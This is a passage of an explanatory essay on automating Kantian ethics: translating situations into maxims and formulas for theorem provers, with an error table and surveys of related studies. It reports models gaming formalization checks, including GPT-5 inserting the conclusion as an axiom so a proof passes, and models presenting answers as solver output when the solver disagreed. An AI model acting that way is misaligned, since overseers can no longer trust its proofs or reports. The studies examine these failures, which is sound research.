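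Arvan bases his own proposal on how people cope with the problem. They imagine different pasts and futures, including how they would feel if others objected to what they had done, and they keep renegotiating the meaning of moral terms with one another. He thinks that machines could do this more reliably than people because they can process more information. Anna would have to consider what Ben will call her request once he learns that she can't repay him, as well as what he calls it today. Unlike the formal remedies, this method gives the person affected a say in the description. But Anna does the imagining, and if she expects never to see Ben again, she has little reason to do it honestly.

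## Turning a situation into logical input

In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh proposes an "ethics engine" that would describe actions itself instead of relying on people. An input parser would turn a real dilemma into a maxim, the prover would evaluate the maxim, and an output parser would turn the verdict into an instruction. Singh built only the prover, and she calls translating real situations into maxims an open problem.

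Singh's example is a drone that has to decide whether to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital. The drone starts with camera images, a map and its orders. From these, the input parser has to work out that one building is a hospital, that shrapnel could reach it, and that the hospital belongs in the maxim. For the last step, Singh suggests rules of thumb about "moral closeness", or machine learning. The output parser then has to choose among the remaining options. If the prover shows that bombing this factory for this purpose is forbidden, the drone could still wait, choose another target or ask an officer.

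### Where a translation can go wrong

The example of Anna's false promise shows the steps from a situation to a verdict. A prover can accept the input even if it has any of the errors in the last column.

| Step | Correct version | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the facts | Anna cannot repay Ben. | The software doesn't know her finances and takes the promise to be honest. |
| Word the maxim | "When short of money, I will make a false promise, to get the money." | The act becomes "ask for a loan". |
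| Choose the symbols | The maxim and the background facts both use `falsePromise`. | The facts use `lie`, so they never apply to the maxim. |
| Write the formulas | Paid(x) → Believed(x) | Believed(x) → Paid(x) |
| Add background facts | If everyone in need lies, lenders stop believing them. | This fact is missing, or the software invents another. |
| Act on the result | Anna does not make the promise. | The prover runs out of time, and the software treats this as permission. |

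The reversed arrow is easy to overlook. In the earlier proof, Anna gets no money because she gets it only if someone believes her promise, and nobody does. With the arrow reversed, she gets the money if someone believes her, but she could also get it if nobody does. A model finder then returns a situation in which nobody believes Anna and she still gets the money, so her lie passes the test.

A prover rejects formulas that break the logic's grammar, and a consistency check can find premises that contradict each other. The errors in the table can get past both checks.

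### Forming maxims without being a moral agent

*Kantian deontology for AI* (Sanwoolu, 2025) deals mainly with the wording of the maxim. Sanwoolu accepts that AI systems aren't moral agents in Kant's sense, which requires free will and the ability to act out of respect for the moral law. But a child who tells the truth only because a parent demands it still acts as the principle of honesty requires. Sanwoolu argues that an AI system could likewise form maxims and test them with the Formula of Universal Law without being a moral agent.

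Forming a maxim takes what Kantians call practical judgment. Suppose someone promised Toby $5,000 under duress. The maxim "I ought to keep my promises" seems to apply, but it needs revising once one notices the duress. Sanwoolu thinks that transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, have a functional equivalent of this ability because they interpret each word in its context, and so can distinguish "lies" in "speak no lies" from "lies" in "he lies down". But distinguishing two meanings of a word is much easier than knowing which facts matter morally.

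A test with Google's Gemini in 2024 is better evidence. Sanwoolu told it that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven and asked for Harry's maxim. Gemini answered that Harry would use such an oven even though it wastes energy, and that this could not be a universal law. Asked for other possibilities, it gave three:

- Harry uses whatever appliances are available, which probably fails.
- He uses this oven because he can't afford a better one, which might pass or fail.
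- He uses it just this once while working towards a better solution, which probably passes.

These candidate maxims are sensible, and an input parser needs a way to produce them. But Gemini had no information about why Harry used the oven, so it couldn't identify his maxim. A more capable model would have the same problem without an explanation from Harry.

Sanwoolu also notes that Gemini rejected maxims for their bad consequences, such as depleted resources, instead of looking for a contradiction in what Harry wills. A prover could apply the right test, but in Sanwoolu's proposal the language model does the testing in prose, without formal logic. Sanwoolu suggests training a system on the behaviour of a Kantian agent, which requires examples with maxims that someone has already worded well. The proposal therefore helps with noticing facts and wording maxims, but not with writing formulas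 or supplying reliable background facts.

### When success means that the proof works

Other researchers have language models write the formulas. In *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 statements such as "I crushed the frog" and asked it which moral principle the act violated and why. The model then translated its explanation into Prolog, a programming language based on if-then rules. For the frog, the rules were that crushing is compression, compression is a pushing force, and a frog is an animal.

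A solver tries to derive a violation from these rules and others the researchers supplied, such as the rule that physically harming an animal violates the principle of care. It treats two terms as matching if their meanings are similar enough, which lets it connect "pushing force" to "physical harm". If the solver finds no proof, or proves a different violation from the one the model gave, the program discards the unused facts, prompts the model for missing ones and tries again.

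After three rounds of revision, 65.1% of the explanations for 166 easy statements and 55.2% of those for 145 hard ones were valid. When the model reasoned step by step in English, the figures were 22.9% and 10.3%. But an explanation counted as valid if the solver derived the violation the model had named. Because the model supplies both the facts and the answer, an explanation with matching mistakes in both also counts as valid. The model's accuracy in naming the right violation rose by only three to five percentage points.

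*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) extended this approach to deontic logic. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model translated 103 short arguments, many of them from bioethics, into four logics for Isabelle/HOL, including standard deontic logic and Carmo and Jones's dyadic logic, which Singh uses. The best combination was GPT-4o with standard deontic logic, for which Isabelle verified 80 of the 103 explanations (77.67%) within three rounds of revision. First-order logic produced fewer grammatical errors but also fewer verified explanations. The study counts successful proofs and grammatical errors, but doesn't measure whether the formulas mean the same as the English.

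In one of the arguments, a patient who is severely confused by a fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the conclusion is that one ought to give it. When the first proof failed, GPT-4o added the premise that one ought to treat when the benefit is the primary consideration and the reason against treatment no longer counts. This fills the gap by assuming nearly the whole conclusion. The premise may be correct, but it is a moral claim that the original argument didn't contain, and Olson's rule against moral terms in the background facts would exclude it.

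At Google DeepMind, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had the model Gemma-4 31B extract moral dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels. The model encoded each dilemma as a situation P and two duties, D₁ and D₂. Z3, a program that checks whether formulas can be true together, then tested three conditions:

- P ∧ D₁ can be true.
- P ∧ D₂ can be true.
- P ∧ D₁ ∧ D₂ cannot be true.

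Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues point out that Z3 checks the encoding, not whether it matches the story. Suppose that in a story Carl asks Anna where Ben is hiding, and the model encodes the situation as "Anna either tells Carl the truth, and Ben dies, or lies". Her duties to be truthful and to save Ben then conflict, so the case passes even if she could have locked the door and called the police.

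### Comparing the formulas with the text

One way to test a translation is to turn the formulas back into English. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025), a follow-up by Quan's group, does this with fixed rules, then scores the result's cosine similarity to the original sentence. If a formula leaves out a building that the sentence mentions, so does the English version, and the score falls. This method needs no expert, but it may miss errors of direction. "Lenders pay only borrowers they believe" and "lenders believe only borrowers they pay" contain the same words, but the logical arrow between paying and believing is reversed, which is the error that let Anna's lie pass.

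Researchers can also compare a translation with an expert's. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, used 22 passages on handling complaints from Australia's consumer code for telecommunications. Their target was defeasible deontic logic, a language of rules about obligations, permissions and prohibitions in which one rule can override another. They scored the translations with six questions:

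1. Do the rules cover the whole passage?
2. Is each rule grammatical?
3. Does it have the right meaning?
4. Does it correctly state an obligation, permission or prohibition?
5. Are its conditions right?
6. Do its symbols have clear names, and does it reuse earlier ones where appropriate?

A fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote 45 rules, and 36 of them fully matched one of the expert's 52. When one model chose the symbols and another wrote the rules, most errors came from the choice of symbols. Models repeatedly created a symbol for complying with a particular clause but didn't use it when they translated that clause, so the rules weren't connected.

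A mismatch with the expert isn't always an error, because some of the extra rules were arguably justified by the text. Experts also disagree with one another. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. They agreed on about 3% of the rules, even when differently written rules with the same meaning counted as agreement. After they settled on a common set of terms, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. No authority decides which formula captures Anna's promise in the way a court can eventually decide what a disputed provision means.

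Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, measured whether the final answer was right. Five language models translated confidentiality agreements, and claims about them, into first-order logic. Z3 checked whether each claim followed from the contract, contradicted it or did neither. The answer was correct in 74.5% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6's translations and in 42.1% to 60.3% with those of the other four models. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 48%. Some translations included rights and duties that the contract didn't mention.

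All five models scored higher when they answered from the formulas themselves, and Claude reached 83.0%. But the models often presented an answer as the solver's result when running Z3 on the same formulas gave a different one. This happened in 15.3% of cases with GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% with Qwen2.5-72B. An ethics engine therefore has to run the solver instead of asking a language model to predict its answer.

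### Can models find the errors?

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) looked for unfaithful translations that let a proof succeed where a faithful translation would fail. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated 303 logic problems for Lean, another theorem prover. When a model wrote the formulas and the proof together, 87% to 99% of its outputs passed Lean's checks, and the researchers found no systematic cheating.

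The results changed when the models had to commit to the formulas first and write the proof in a second step. GPT-5 added an axiom during the second step in 107 of 909 attempts. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Comparing the two steps reveals such additions, but not the errors of DeepSeek-R1, which tended to mistranslate premises in the first step. In a problem from the single-step test, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the language model checking the translations missed the error.

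More recent models are still unreliable at checking translations. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, had experts match phrases in 460 mathematical statements with the corresponding parts of their Lean translations and mark the errors. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, found every error in only 34.3% of the faulty translations. In another test, which withheld the context needed to judge some translations, GPT-6 Astra recognized only 28.2% of these as undecidable.

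Experts can mistranslate even mathematics, which should be easier to translate than ethics because its terms have agreed definitions. Feng and colleagues cite an expert-made benchmark in which the translation of a theorem about both real and complex vector spaces covered only the complex ones. Other experts later corrected the translation. None of these studies measures how faithfully models translate maxims for Kant's test.

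### What a proof certifies

Language models can already write many proofs that pass a prover's checks, as Kim and colleagues found with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The proof in Anna's case takes only a few lines, but the wording of her maxim and the claim about how lenders would react are harder to get right and open to doubt.

A prover certifies that a conclusion follows from certain premises. For the verdict on Anna to be correct, those premises must also be true of her situation, and the conclusion must mean what the developer says it means. Proving more theorems from the same formulas cannot establish either condition. A stronger prover can make a bad translation more dangerous, because it is more likely to find any contradiction hidden in the premises and can then prove any verdict.

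Translations are easier to test when proofs take less effort. A developer can remove one premise at a time to see which ones the verdict depends on, or replace the false promise with an honest one. The printed definitions in *Automated Kantian Ethics* prohibit the honest promise too, but a developer can recognize this as an error only by already knowing that an honest promise should pass.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that when a solver can't reach a definite answer, it could find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle the question, and a lawyer could decide whether to accept them. In Anna's case, the program might report that her plan fails if lenders stop believing people in need once everyone in need lies. A person could then judge that claim about lenders without reading the whole encoding, but would still be trusting the software to have recorded Anna's promise as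 false.
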